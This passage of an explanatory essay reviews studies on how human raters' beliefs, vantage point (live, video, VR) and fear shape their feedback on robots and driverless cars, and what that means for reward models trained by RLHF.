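Raters also fill gaps in their knowledge with their opinion of the system's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), gives the example of two routes to the same place, a shorter one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. A rater who sees a car complete both drives may prefer the shorter route, which is sensible if the car will always drive that well. If the trained car drives less well, that preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

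Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real judgements by recruiting 259 people online and showing them pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Each pair showed one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely and obey the law, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. After checks for attention and quality, the analysis covered 46 people in each group.

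Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other was. Neither group differed significantly from the controls, and the researchers used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain.

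Raters who know how reliable the machine is don't always train it better, either. In a separate test with simulated raters, the learning agent had to cross a grid with dangerous squares, and some of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, raters who knew this trained it to a better average score (−7.4) than raters who thought it was flawless (−8.5). When a tenth were random, the raters who thought it was flawless got the better result, 3.1 against 1.5.

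In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang instead changed what participants believed about the surroundings. The 211 participants helped plan a route for Elfie, a cartoon elf, across a grid full of holes to a cookie. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable, and told others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new plan.

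The warning made people rate a slip near the edge as more likely, and their feedback shifted towards routes that avoided the holes. The change in belief accounted for a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations in feedback (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). The instructions also affected feedback in a way that the measured belief did not explain, perhaps partly because some participants took them as a hint. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the result depended on the type of feedback, so a developer could not avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

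Elfie's goal and the penalty for falling were the same for everyone. A reward model built on the assumption that all participants had correct beliefs about the ground would still have represented some of them as disliking walking near edges. Most participants were undergraduates, the instructions were blunt, and nobody ever saw Elfie slip or arrive, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strong such beliefs are after a month of riding in driverless taxis. It does show that they can change feedback when nobody's values have changed.

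### Showing raters what they missed

Developers could give remote raters the missing information. For example, a robot with a force sensor can log how hard it pressed, and the developer can show that measurement beside the clip.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how raters respond to extra information of this sort. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game in which a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal, and then compared pairs of routes. One group of 39 saw the points the vehicle earned on each route, another of 43 saw how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones, and a control group of 42 saw only the routes. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but each group's choices followed its numbers more closely than the controls' choices did (p < 0.01 for both). Reward models trained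 on those choices also led to near-perfect play more often at most dataset sizes.

That is good evidence that raters use what is on the screen. But the numbers they saw came from the game's true scoring rule, which the researchers had written. A developer who could calculate the same kind of numbers for a robot handing over mugs would already know how bad the pain was and wouldn't need to ask anybody. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same point and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

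They also tried interventions that a developer could use. Training ten people per group to judge routes in a particular way worked within the same game. In a new game, those taught to count points still did so, but those taught to judge the quality of decisions did no better than the controls. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. Changing the wording of the question had small effects, and in a version of the game with an element of chance, one question significantly shifted people towards a way of judging it was not designed to encourage.

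A force reading would give the rater more information than the bare clip but less than the screen full of answers. The developer can measure force without knowing anyone's values, and the reading would correct a rater who thought painful handovers were rare, as long as he knew which forces hurt. But he may not know what 35 newtons feels like, and it might feel different from a mug handle against a palm than from a strap across a surgical scar. The person in the room feels the pain directly and doesn't have to infer it from a number.

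Experiments on remote control suggest that how people receive the information also matters. In *Electrically-Evoked Proximity Sensation Can Enhance Fine Finger Control in Telerobotic Pinch*, people used a distant gripper to pinch an object. When electrical stimulation let them feel how close the gripper was, they first touched the object with 68% less force than with ordinary vision. From the same viewing angle, visual assistance reduced the force by 24%, which was not statistically significant. However, the participants were controlling the gripper, and a rater with time to study a graph might use a visual display better than they did.

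Many existing recordings have no force data to show a rater. *TacClip* (2026) warns that purely visual demonstrations can omit forces on which success depends. *FACT* (2026) describes large first-person video collections used in robot learning as "largely force-blind" and presents 2,000 hours of people handling objects, recorded together with calibrated touch measurements.

AI can also estimate touch from the images. *EgoTac* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 5.7 million pairs of images and touch readings. On the kinds of data it was trained on, its average error was below 0.06 newtons, about the weight of a sheet of paper. That is far better than people seem to manage by eye, and a developer might use such a model to label old clips for raters. A similar system, *TouchAnnotator* (2026), outputs relative sensor responses rather than calibrated forces, and it is sensitive to blur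 and to hands that stay out of sight for long. Both systems estimate contact at the hand doing the touching, not what the person being touched feels.

### What the person in the room can't see

The woman taking the mug knows whether it hurt her but not whether it hurt the last ten people, so her feedback can also mislead. Suppose each recipient tries one slow handover and one fast one and says which was better. By the formula, those the fast one didn't hurt prefer it 88% of the time, and those it hurt prefer it 2% of the time. Since 60% aren't hurt, recipients prefer the fast handover in about 54% of the comparisons, even though it is worse on average.

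Everyone in this example reports their own experience correctly, but each comparison records only which handover a person preferred, not how strongly, so many mild preferences outweigh fewer strong ones. A reward model that had the force readings could learn to score hard and gentle handovers separately, and would then rank the slow handover first. A model that had only the video would slightly favour the fast handover, even if all the feedback came from the people who took the mugs.

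Passengers can also fail to notice near misses. A passenger looking at her phone while a driverless taxi squeezes past a cyclist will remember a quick trip. Dandekar and colleagues point out that judging a clip only by what happened ignores what could have happened during a risky action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. A remote rater with footage from several cameras can see how close the cyclist was, and may be the better judge of whether the car should have tried to pass.

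People near a machine also learn little about what it didn't do, especially if they are the ones who stop it. Shaheen and colleagues note that a cautious user may never let a system attempt the action that would correct her mistaken belief. For example, a patient who thinks the fast handover would hurt her half the time values it at 5, so she always asks for the slow one. If it would hurt her only one time in ten, it would be worth 7.4 to her, but neither she nor the developer would find out.

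## Do people beside a robot rate it differently from people watching it on a screen?

They often do, but most of the differences are small and they don't all go in the same direction. Researchers have tested this directly with a handful of robots, most of them slow and indoors. The pedestrian and the contractor in the invented case differ in six ways, and hardly any of the experiments changed just one of these, so the results depend on what else changed along with the screen.

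### The same robot, live and on video

In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006) asked 15 staff and students at the University of Hertfordshire to sit in an armchair while a robot brought them a TV remote control from the front, the left or the right. The same people also watched videos of the robot doing this for an actor, half of them before the live trials, so who was recruited can't explain any difference between their live and video ratings. Differences in information, risk and fear still could, though probably not by much, because the robot slowed to 0.25 metres per second near the chair and stopped about half a metre away.

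Both live and on video, most people liked the robot approaching from the front least, although the researchers had expected them to prefer this direction, where they could see the robot the whole time. Each person's live and video answers agreed 87% of the time about the robot's speed, 60% to 80% about its stopping distance, 85% about the worst direction and a little under 60% about the best.

Chance accounts for much of this agreement. Judging by the published percentages, 11 of 13 people named the front as the worst direction in the live trial, and 11 named it on video. Two unrelated sets of answers with those totals would agree 74% of the time on average, so the observed 85% is weak evidence that individuals gave the same answer both times.

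Six of the 14 people who named a favourite direction changed it between live and video. The changes cancelled out, so both versions ended with seven votes for the right, six for the left and one for the front. A developer who pooled the answers would train the same robot from either version, but one who used the video answers to suit a robot to each owner would get it wrong for six of the 14. Woods and colleagues think most of those who switched had no strong preference between left and right. If so, they might also have switched between two live trials.

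Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues used more people and a more demanding task in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (2024). Forty participants wearing chest cameras met a wheeled robot in a university laboratory, and another 40 each watched one of the recordings online. With a simulated version of the robot, 40 more people steered an avatar around a copy of the laboratory and a further 40 watched recordings of those sessions.

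When the task was only to follow the robot around obstacles, people who watched the laboratory videos rated it more competent than the people who had followed it did (5.05 against 4.65 out of 7, p = 0.05). In another task, the robot led people to pictures and asked them to count objects in them. Those who took part, in the laboratory or the simulation, rated the robot more competent than those who watched did (5.56 against 5.20). Perhaps a robot seems more competent to someone it has just helped find a picture than to a spectator, but the experiment can't confirm that.

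Discomfort was low in every group. In the picture task, viewers rated the real robot slightly less discomforting than people beside it did (1.71 against 2.06, p = 0.06), as expected if being there adds some unease. But in the following task, viewers of the simulated robot reported slightly more discomfort than people beside the real one (2.47 against 2.17, also p = 0.06). Tsoi and colleagues made 24 comparisons (the live group against three others, on four measures, in two tasks), and about one would reach p = 0.05 by chance.

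The viewers saw roughly what the participants had seen, but without sound and without choosing where to walk. They were also different people, recruited through Prolific and paid $5 for about 20 minutes, while the live participants came through flyers or word of mouth and earned $15 an hour. Tsoi and colleagues suggest repeating the study with everyone in person. Watching the real robot on video took more effort than meeting it (3.05 versus 1.98 out of 7), which may matter for contractors who watch robots all day.

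Watching on a screen may affect people's ratings less when the robot only talks. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), people who watched a small-talk robot online raised similar concerns to those who had chatted with it, such as what it said and what its body looked like. Neither group had reason to worry that the robot would hurt them.

### Changing only the viewpoint

Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, had 24 people in virtual reality watch a simulated robot drive between two groups of pedestrians. Only the viewpoint changed. Each person watched from overhead, through the eyes of the pedestrian closest to the robot's path, and through the eyes of the one farthest from it in the same group. The robot passed the near pedestrian at 0.95 metres and the far one at 2.53 metres. Of the six differences, the experiment mainly varied information, because the participants were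 the same throughout and none of them could get hurt.

The robot behaved in three ways: a conventional planner steered it smoothly, a learned planner moved it out of the pedestrians' way earlier, or it followed the learned path but also slowed down and nodded at the viewer. Participants rated how "disturbing" the robot was, using words such as scary and creepy, and how "sociable" it was, using words such as friendly and trustworthy.

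Disturbance ratings averaged 2.7 out of 7 from the near pedestrian's position, compared with about 2.3 from overhead and 2.2 from the far pedestrian's position. Both differences from the near position were statistically significant. Seeing the robot at eye level made it more disturbing only when it also came close, since ratings from the far pedestrian's position were about the same as those from overhead.

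The average sociability ratings show a different pattern:

| What the robot did | Overhead | Near pedestrian | Far pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Earlier change of lane | 3.99 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Earlier change of lane, with a nod | 3.99 | 4.48 | 4.71 |

From overhead, the average rating was the same with or without the nod. From the near pedestrian's position, the nod raised the rating by almost a point (p = 0.02). It makes sense that people would prefer a nod directed at them, but Agrawal and colleagues did not report a test of whether the nod's effect varied with the viewpoint. The robot also slowed to 60% of its speed while nodding, which may explain part of the increase.

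Researchers sometimes ask remote raters to imagine how a robot seems to someone near it. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), online participants watched overhead videos and rated how competent they thought the robot seemed to the person following it. This is better than asking how competent the robot seemed to them, because it directs their attention to the person whose impression matters. But they would still have to guess what a gesture meant to that person, and the gesture is barely noticeable from above.

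### A factory truck in reality and in a headset

In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) used a driverless warehouse order-picking truck, which is heavier and more threatening than most laboratory robots. Ten assembly and logistics workers stood still while the truck drove towards them at up to 1.6 metres per second, slowed down, flashed an amber light and swerved around them. Each worker did this once on the factory site and once in a virtual copy with realistic driving sounds. All ten worked for the company that makes the truck, which may have led them to rate it more favourably in both versions.

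The truck followed one of three paths, which the researchers called aggressive, medium and calm depending on how much room it left. During each pass, the workers held a pressure-sensitive trigger and squeezed it harder the more threatened they felt. The trigger records when somebody felt in danger, which a questionnaire afterwards can miss. Workers beside the real truck squeezed mostly as it began to swerve, but in the headset they squeezed throughout the approach.

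They also felt less safe in the headset, rating their safety there 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale, averaged over the three paths. On the aggressive path they held the trigger for an average of 6.4 seconds in virtual reality and 3.8 seconds in reality. Three of the workers said they felt less safe in the headset even though they knew nothing there could hit them.

A real risk of injury would have produced the opposite result. When asked to compare the two versions, the workers said on average that the virtual truck seemed closer and slightly faster, which is a likelier explanation. If that is right, the headset distorted their sense of distance and speed, and this outweighed any fear the real truck added.

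The workers' safety ratings put the three paths in the same order in both versions, with the aggressive path the least safe and the calm one the safest. Their trigger presses matched this order for the aggressive path, but the order of the other two differed between versions. In the headset, workers held the trigger longer on the calm path than on the medium one (2.4 seconds against 1.8) and pressed harder overall. Beside the real truck, they held it for slightly less time on the calm path (0.9 seconds against 1.1). With ten people and such variable responses, this reversal could easily be noise.

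Earlier research on distance also gives conflicting results. Howey and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people let a physical robot come closer than a virtual one. Tsoi and colleagues cite one by Bainbridge and colleagues, in which people gave a robot more personal space when it was in the room than when they saw it on live video. These results may be compatible, because a robot seen in a headset seems to approach the wearer, perhaps from closer than intended, while a robot on a flat screen can't enter the viewer's personal space. Compared with using live judges, using judges in headsets may therefore make a robot more cautious, while using judges who watch video may make it bolder.

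The factory workers also designed their own paths for the truck, but only in virtual reality. They generally left about as much sideways room as the medium path did and started the swerve as early as the calm path did. If the headset made the truck look closer than it was, they may have left more room than they would want on the factory floor.

### Watching a robot touch someone

In *A Video-Based Crowdsourcing Study on User Perceptions of Physically Assistive Robots*, Li and Seifi (2025) tested whether video can represent touch. A robot arm wiped a mark off each participant's forearm with a damp sponge, lifted a blanket off their legs and pulled a sleeve up their arm. After each task, the 16 participants watched videos of it and rated how similar the videos felt to the real thing, from 1 (totally different) to 9 (the same). The average ratings for the three tasks ranged from 7.4 to 7.9.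 Most participants preferred videos with the sound of the robot's motors.

These ratings are high, but they come from people whose forearms the robot had just wiped. Li and Seifi acknowledge that the participants could remember the sponge while they watched, which a remote rater could not do. The participants also judged whether the videos resembled their experience, so the ratings don't show whether they would have given the robot the same scores after only watching it.

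The test covered only slow movement, at 3 centimetres per second. Li and Seifi then showed 110 people online the same tasks at two speeds, the faster one being 30 centimetres per second. For the forearm, these viewers rated the slow wipe warmer and more competent than the fast one, but also more discomforting (2.96 against 2.53). A developer who trained a care robot to minimise viewers' discomfort would therefore make it wipe ten times faster. Research on human touch that Li and Seifi cite has found stroking most pleasant at 3 to 10 centimetres per second and less pleasant at 30. Wiping with a sponge is different from stroking, so the viewers may have been right. But none of the 16 people in the laboratory felt the fast wipe, so they gave no ratings of it to compare with the viewers' ratings.

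However, Li and Seifi cite a 2022 experiment by Kunold that found no evidence that videos of a robot's touch produce the same emotional or behavioural responses as live contact. None of Li and Seifi's own participants had a physical impairment or experience with assistive technology, so neither half of their study included the people most likely to need such a robot.

### Carried by the robot or standing beside it

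All these comparisons put one person near the robot, in reality or in simulation, and another person or viewpoint farther away. In the evacuation experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the participants playing casualties and those playing bystanders were both in the room with the robot. The robot drove to a casualty and then carried that person past a bystander. Each participant kept the same role for six runs: two slow runs at 0.3 metres per second, two fast runs at 0.75, and two runs at 0.5 in which a hidden operator drove the robot.

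The casualty and the bystander normally took part in the same run, so they were judging the same drive by the same robot. Their average ratings still differed:

| Rating | Scale | Bystanders | People carried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1–7 | 5.46 | 4.23 | 1.23 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 1–5 | 4.19 | 3.20 | 0.99 |
| Consistency of its performance | 1–5 | 3.99 | 3.18 | 0.81 |
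| Comfort | 1–5 | 4.42 | 3.91 | 0.51 |
| Safety during parts of the run | 1–5 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 0.44 |
| Relaxation | 1–5 | 4.19 | 3.85 | 0.34 |
| Calm | 1–5 | 4.34 | 4.07 | 0.27 |

The gap in general safety ratings is almost as large as the standard deviation within each group. It is also three times the gap in competence ratings between live participants and video viewers in Tsoi and colleagues' following task, although the two studies measured different things. People near a robot evidently can still judge it differently from one another.

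On the five-point questions, the people the robot carried differed most from the bystanders in how much they trusted the robot and how consistent they found it. They probably rated safety lower partly because they had information the bystanders lacked, since they felt jolts and hesitations that bystanders could hardly see. Fear is less likely to be the main reason, because it should have produced some of the largest gaps in calm and relaxation, and the people carried were only a little less calm. However, Pandey and colleagues did not measure the jolts, and psychology and computing students in front of an experimenter may prefer not to admit that a slow robot scared them.

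The size of the gap also depends on the question. It is about a fifth of the scale for general safety and about a ninth for safety during particular parts of the run. A passenger who finds each stage fairly safe may still hesitate to call the whole ride safe.

### How the safety index works

The safety index that Pandey and colleagues fitted, which appeared to contradict these ratings, estimates how safe a person should feel from the robot's distance and speed. Leaving out some notation, it is

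index = ((d − s − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

where d is the distance between the person and the robot in metres and s is the distance the robot would need to stop at its present speed. (When the robot is moving away, s counts as negative.) The other two numbers come from a standard classification of personal distances, in which intimate space ends at 0.46 metres and public space begins at 3.7. A result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1, so the index runs from unsafe at 0 to safe at 1.

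The exponent ρ (rho) adjusts the index to the person. Suppose a robot is 2 metres away, approaching at 0.75 metres per second, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.28 metres to stop, and the fraction in the formula is 0.39. The index is also 0.39 when ρ is 1. It falls to 0.15 when ρ is 2, which would suit someone nervous, and rises to 0.76 when ρ is 0.29, because raising a fraction to a power below 1 makes it larger.

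After the experiment, Pandey and colleagues used distances and speeds from the robot's camera to find the value of ρ that brought the index closest to each participant's safety ratings. ρ averaged 0.29 for the people carried and 0.97 for the bystanders. They took the lower value to mean that the people carried tolerated closeness better and felt safer, probably because they expected the robot to come near.

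### Why the index and the ratings disagree

A low ρ means that a person felt safer than the robot's distance and speed would predict, not necessarily that the person felt safe. Suppose the robot passes a bystander far enough away for the fraction to be 0.9, and her safety rating, converted to the same scale, is also 0.9. Her ρ is 1. The robot pulls up close to a casualty, where the fraction is 0.2, and he rates his safety at 0.7. His ρ is about 0.22, the value that turns 0.2 into 0.7. He felt less safe than she did, but his ρ is much lower because the formula predicted that he would feel much less safe than he did.

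The fitted index was also lower for the people being carried (0.85 against 0.94), although Pandey and colleagues at one point call this group's values "higher". In their conclusion, they again say that bystanders felt safer, as they had predicted and as participants reported.

The two averages of ρ also come from different stretches of the route, chosen because the index needs the person to be in the camera's view. For the people carried, the researchers fitted ρ to a question about the robot's approach to pick them up. For the bystanders, they used a question about the robot's drive towards them from the pick-up point. The ride itself, which most distinguished the two roles, therefore had no influence on ρ, even though a passenger could be relaxed as the empty robot approached and unhappy during the next 11 metres.

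The index also conflicts with riders' safety ratings over repeated rides. Each participant did two runs in each mode, and for riders the index fell from 0.88 on the first run to 0.83 on the second (p < 0.001). Pandey and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure reduced riders' perceived safety, but the safety ratings riders gave for parts of the run rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5.

In the published method, each participant has a single value of ρ for all six runs, so the index can fall between the first and second runs only if the robot's distance or speed changed, for instance because it came a little closer. A passenger becoming more nervous can't lower it. The ratings are better evidence of how safe people felt, and they suggest that passengers got used to the robot.

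The bystanders' ratings barely changed, from 4.29 to 4.30, and the gap between the roles on this question shrank from 0.71 points on the first run in each mode to 0.19 on the second. Much of the initial gap may have come from the passengers' unfamiliarity with the ride. If so, a robot trained only on feedback from first-time passengers would be trained partly on their surprise.

But familiarity doesn't always raise ratings. In *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024), 21 people repeatedly walked past Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Eleven had encountered the robot in person before, and ten knew it only from photos and videos. Those who had encountered it gave it slightly lower safety ratings (3.3 against 3.5 out of 5, p = 0.03), although the researchers had expected them to feel safer. The two groups kept about the same distance from it.

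These people weren't randomly assigned to meet a robot dog, so they may differ from the others in other ways. But their comments suggest what a person can learn from being near one. One participant thought Spot's inconsistent reactions might scare people. Another felt less comfortable close to Spot after it seemed to stumble, which a promotional video would probably not show.

### Passengers and people watching drives

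No experiment seems to have asked both passengers and video viewers to rate the same real car rides. The closest is a study by He and colleagues, in which simulator participants and online raters encountered the same merging scenario, but neither group was in a moving car.

Researchers have mostly tried to make viewers feel more like occupants. For *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025), volunteers watched recorded drives on three screens, with the rear view in a small window positioned like a mirror. The researchers trained them to adopt the driver's perspective and had them score risk frame by frame. Half an hour of footage yielded about 14,600 ratings. The training could not reproduce the physical forces an occupant feels, such as being pushed against a seat belt.

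In *Personal space of autonomous car's passengers sitting in the driver's seat* (Ferrier-Barbut, Vaufreydaz and colleagues, 2018), participants wore a headset showing 360-degree video from the driver's seat of a self-driving car. They watched pedestrians move around the car and said "stop" when they felt uncomfortable. The study found a zone around the car in which pedestrians caused discomfort, and it did not correlate with the risk of collision. Its size didn't depend on which side the pedestrians passed or how many there were. People may treat the space around a car somewhat like the space around their bodies, at least in a headset. The zone is worth measuring again in a real car, because the virtual truck in the factory study seemed too close.

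*Passengers' acceptance and perceptions of risk while riding in an automated vehicle* reports a study in which people rode in a real automated car on public roads for ten minutes. They rated how risky they found manoeuvres such as turning and braking, and the researchers compared their attitudes before and after the ride. That comparison is useful to a company worried about hesitant customers, but the study did not compare riders with people who only watched. Driverless-taxi companies are best placed to do so, because they already record their journeys and ask passengers for ratings.

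### Which differences would change a trained robot?

A uniform gap in ratings cancels out in comparisons, so position matters for training if it changes how judges rank a robot's options. Tsoi and colleagues couldn't test this because their robot had only one way of doing each task. Hashimoto and colleagues gave Spot two postures, one tall with its arm raised and one crouching. On average, participants felt safer with the crouching robot. The researchers found no evidence that this preference depended on whether people had met Spot before, although with 21 participants they could easily have missed a modest difference. These results suggest that comparisons from either group would train Spot to crouch.

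The rater's position would affect training most clearly in the case of the nodding robot. If one point of sociability counts as one point of reward, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that overhead viewers would choose the nod over the same path without it half the time, while the near pedestrian would choose it 73% of the time. A reward model trained on overhead videos would therefore assign no value to nodding, and a robot trained with that model would learn not to nod if nodding took any extra time. The difference is smaller for the earlier change of lane. Both positions favour it over the smooth path, but the near pedestrian would choose it 59% of the time and the overhead viewer 52%, so a developer relying on overhead ratings might give it up too readily for a slightly faster route.

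With the nod, the average disturbance rating fell from 2.31 to 2.07 for viewers overhead but rose from 2.51 to 2.91 for the near pedestrian. Agrawal and colleagues found no significant effect of the nod on disturbance, so the rise may be due to chance. If it is real, a nod makes a robot seem both friendlier and more disturbing at close range, and the developer would have to decide which rating to train on.

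A uniform shift in scores can reverse a choice when the best score is in the middle of the scale rather than at the top. The factory study's safety scale ran from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary", so the best score was presumably the middle one, 3. Suppose a worker beside the real truck gives the medium path 3 and the calm path 4. She prefers the medium path, because the calm one wastes space. If the headset makes everything feel one point less safe, she gives the same paths 2 and 3, and prefers the calm one.

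The median rating for the calm path was 4 beside the truck and 3 in the headset. For the medium path, the medians were about the same in both settings. An engineer who relied on the headset ratings would think the calm path was about right, while workers on the factory floor found it safer than it needed to be. Because the headset exaggerated the threat, the engineer would waste some floor space. A flat video that understated the threat could lead the engineer to choose a path that passes too close to people.

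Separating the evacuation experiment's pooled ratings by speed could show whether people carried by a robot rate it differently from bystanders. If passengers minded the fast runs more than bystanders did, a robot trained on bystanders' ratings would drive too fast for the people on board. Pandey and colleagues offer the ratings for each mode and role on request, so the comparison wouldn't require a new experiment.

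## Does fear make someone a better or a worse judge of a robot?

Fear helps people notice that a machine could hurt them and, to some extent, judge how badly, but it helps them much less in judging how likely that is. A frightened judge may therefore be right to object to a robot and still be wrong about which of two robots is safer. Few of the robots in studies comparing live and video viewing were fast enough to frighten anyone much, so most of the evidence comes from studies using electric shocks, card games, simulated drives and a staged fire.

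Psychologists have described fear both as information and as a source of error. A pedestrian who flinches at a delivery robot may have noticed signs of danger that a calm remote rater misses, but she may also exaggerate an unlikely collision and pay less attention to the cyclist behind her. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews evidence for both views. It argues that people's feelings about a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it, and that when the two differ, the feelings often determine what people do.

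"Risk as Feelings" (Loewenstein et al., 2001) distinguishes the dread someone feels while facing a risk from the emotions she expects to feel afterwards, such as regret. A contractor watching a clip of a pedestrian in a robot's path can work out that she would regret standing still, but he is unlikely to feel her dread.

### Fear as a warning

The best-known evidence that fear can provide useful information comes from a card game that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses large enough to outweigh the gains, while the other two paid $50 and were safer. Some players had damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Like everyone else, they avoided the $100 decks after a loss, but they returned to them sooner and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and reportedly wanted to win. Healthy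 players began to sweat slightly, measured as a rise in skin conductance, before drawing from a risky deck, but the patients did not.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who ran the experiment with colleagues, concluded that bodily reactions like this help people act on what they have learned. But as Loewenstein and colleagues point out, the result depends on how the researchers set up the decks. If the $100 decks had paid better in the long run, fear would have cost the healthy players money. A pedestrian's flinch is useful to a developer only if the robots that make people flinch are also the ones that hit them. If people mostly flinch at loud motors, training on flinches will make the robot quieter but not necessarily safer.

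Fear is also fast. A rough signal can reach the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, without passing through the cortex, so a sudden noise can frighten people before they know what made it. This speed is useful to someone when a robot is coming up behind her, but the robot's horn would probably startle her whether or not the robot was about to hit her.

### How bad and how likely

In older experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people waited through a countdown to a possible electric shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose more when they expected a stronger shock. The stated probability of a shock made no difference unless it was zero.

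Another experiment asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome:

| Chance of the outcome | Losing $20 | A brief, painful shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

If people weighed probabilities in proportion, someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock would pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. Participants offered 70 times that amount. To avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, they offered only five or six times the proportional amount.

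This matters for robots because injury risk depends on both probability and severity. Suppose one robot clips an ankle in every 100 passes and another in every 1,000. Pedestrians who are frightened of both imagine the same bruised ankle and might rate the robots about equally, so a reward model trained on their ratings would learn little preference for the safer one. It could also learn to overvalue removing the last trace of risk, which a delivery robot can do only by staying in the depot. In a study of insect sprays, people would pay considerably more to cut the chance of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings.

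Fear also varies for reasons unrelated to the machine. People who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from causes such as floods. The dread people feel about a hazard includes a feeling of having no control, so a passenger without a stop button may fear hard braking more than one who has a button but never presses it, even though both face the same risk of injury.

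Whether fear reduces concern for others is less clear. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that very anxious people pay more attention to threats and tend to see ambiguous situations as threatening, which might leave them less attention for a cyclist. But distress doesn't always make people self-absorbed. In *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, people in pain from ice judged others more sympathetically.

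### Predicting what a frightened person would want

If remote raters aren't frightened, a developer might ask them to imagine that they are, but people tend to be bad at this. People in a calm ("cold") state tend to underestimate how much fear, pain, thirst or craving would change their choices, which is called the *hot–cold empathy gap*. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices* (2013) lists the main experiments. Smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a craving. Other researchers found similar gaps for thirst, for the embarrassment of miming in public, for social pain, and among people addicted to heroin.

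The 2013 paper adds an experiment on disgust, in which people said how much they would pay to avoid eating unpleasant foods. They offered more when they might really have to eat the foods than when the question was hypothetical. People usually show the opposite bias with things they want, saying they would pay more than they actually do. A contractor who imagines a robot brushing against his leg may therefore understate how much he would pay to prevent it.

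None of these experiments involved a robot, and miming is quite different from being run over. The size of the gap is also uncertain. A well-known 2006 experiment found that sexual arousal changed people's answers about the risks they would take. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the experiment with 91 men and women, found a smaller effect.

Remote raters also have to predict somebody else's reaction. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, with five miles still to go and no other transport. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16. They also thought they were more likely than the average student to get out and walk (2.93 against 2.39). Since the students can't all be more worried than average, they were probably underestimating other people's fear or overstating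 their own. A rater asked how "a typical pedestrian" would feel may also underestimate that person's fear.

The review suggests that this depends on how the developer asks. In one experiment, people expected a particular student sitting across the room to choose financial gambles much as they would themselves, but expected the average student to be less cautious. Raters might therefore predict better from a clip of a recognisable person than from a general question about pedestrians. Hiring nervous contractors probably wouldn't help, because in another experiment anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves but not for a hypothetical other person. The likely reason, according to *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, is that people feel weaker emotions when predicting someone else's decision than when making their own.

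A contractor who underestimates a pedestrian's fear may judge injury risk better than she does, because a frightened person would pay far too much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. He would still be wrong about what the encounter was like for her. *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking* recommends directly testing how people behave in an emotional situation, since their present feelings predict it badly.

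### Measuring fear in a simulated car

A developer could try to detect passengers' fear with sensors or a camera instead of asking about it. For *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a driving simulator that moved with the virtual car and reproduced recordings of a real car. The car rounded a bend and stopped at a stop sign, driving either calmly or more abruptly, with or without a pedestrian crossing in front of it. Throughout the drive, participants turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10, while a webcam filmed their faces and electrodes on their fingers recorded skin conductance.

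Comfort fell during cornering and braking, and it fell further when the car drove abruptly. The pedestrian made no significant difference to the lowest comfort ratings when the car drove calmly, but her presence roughly doubled the drop in comfort when it drove abruptly. The car braked the same way whether or not she was there. These passengers seem to have weighed the two parts of risk sensibly, since a person in the road matters much more if the car might not stop. They weighed them better than the people awaiting shocks did, perhaps because they could see and feel the braking and didn't have to react to a stated probability.

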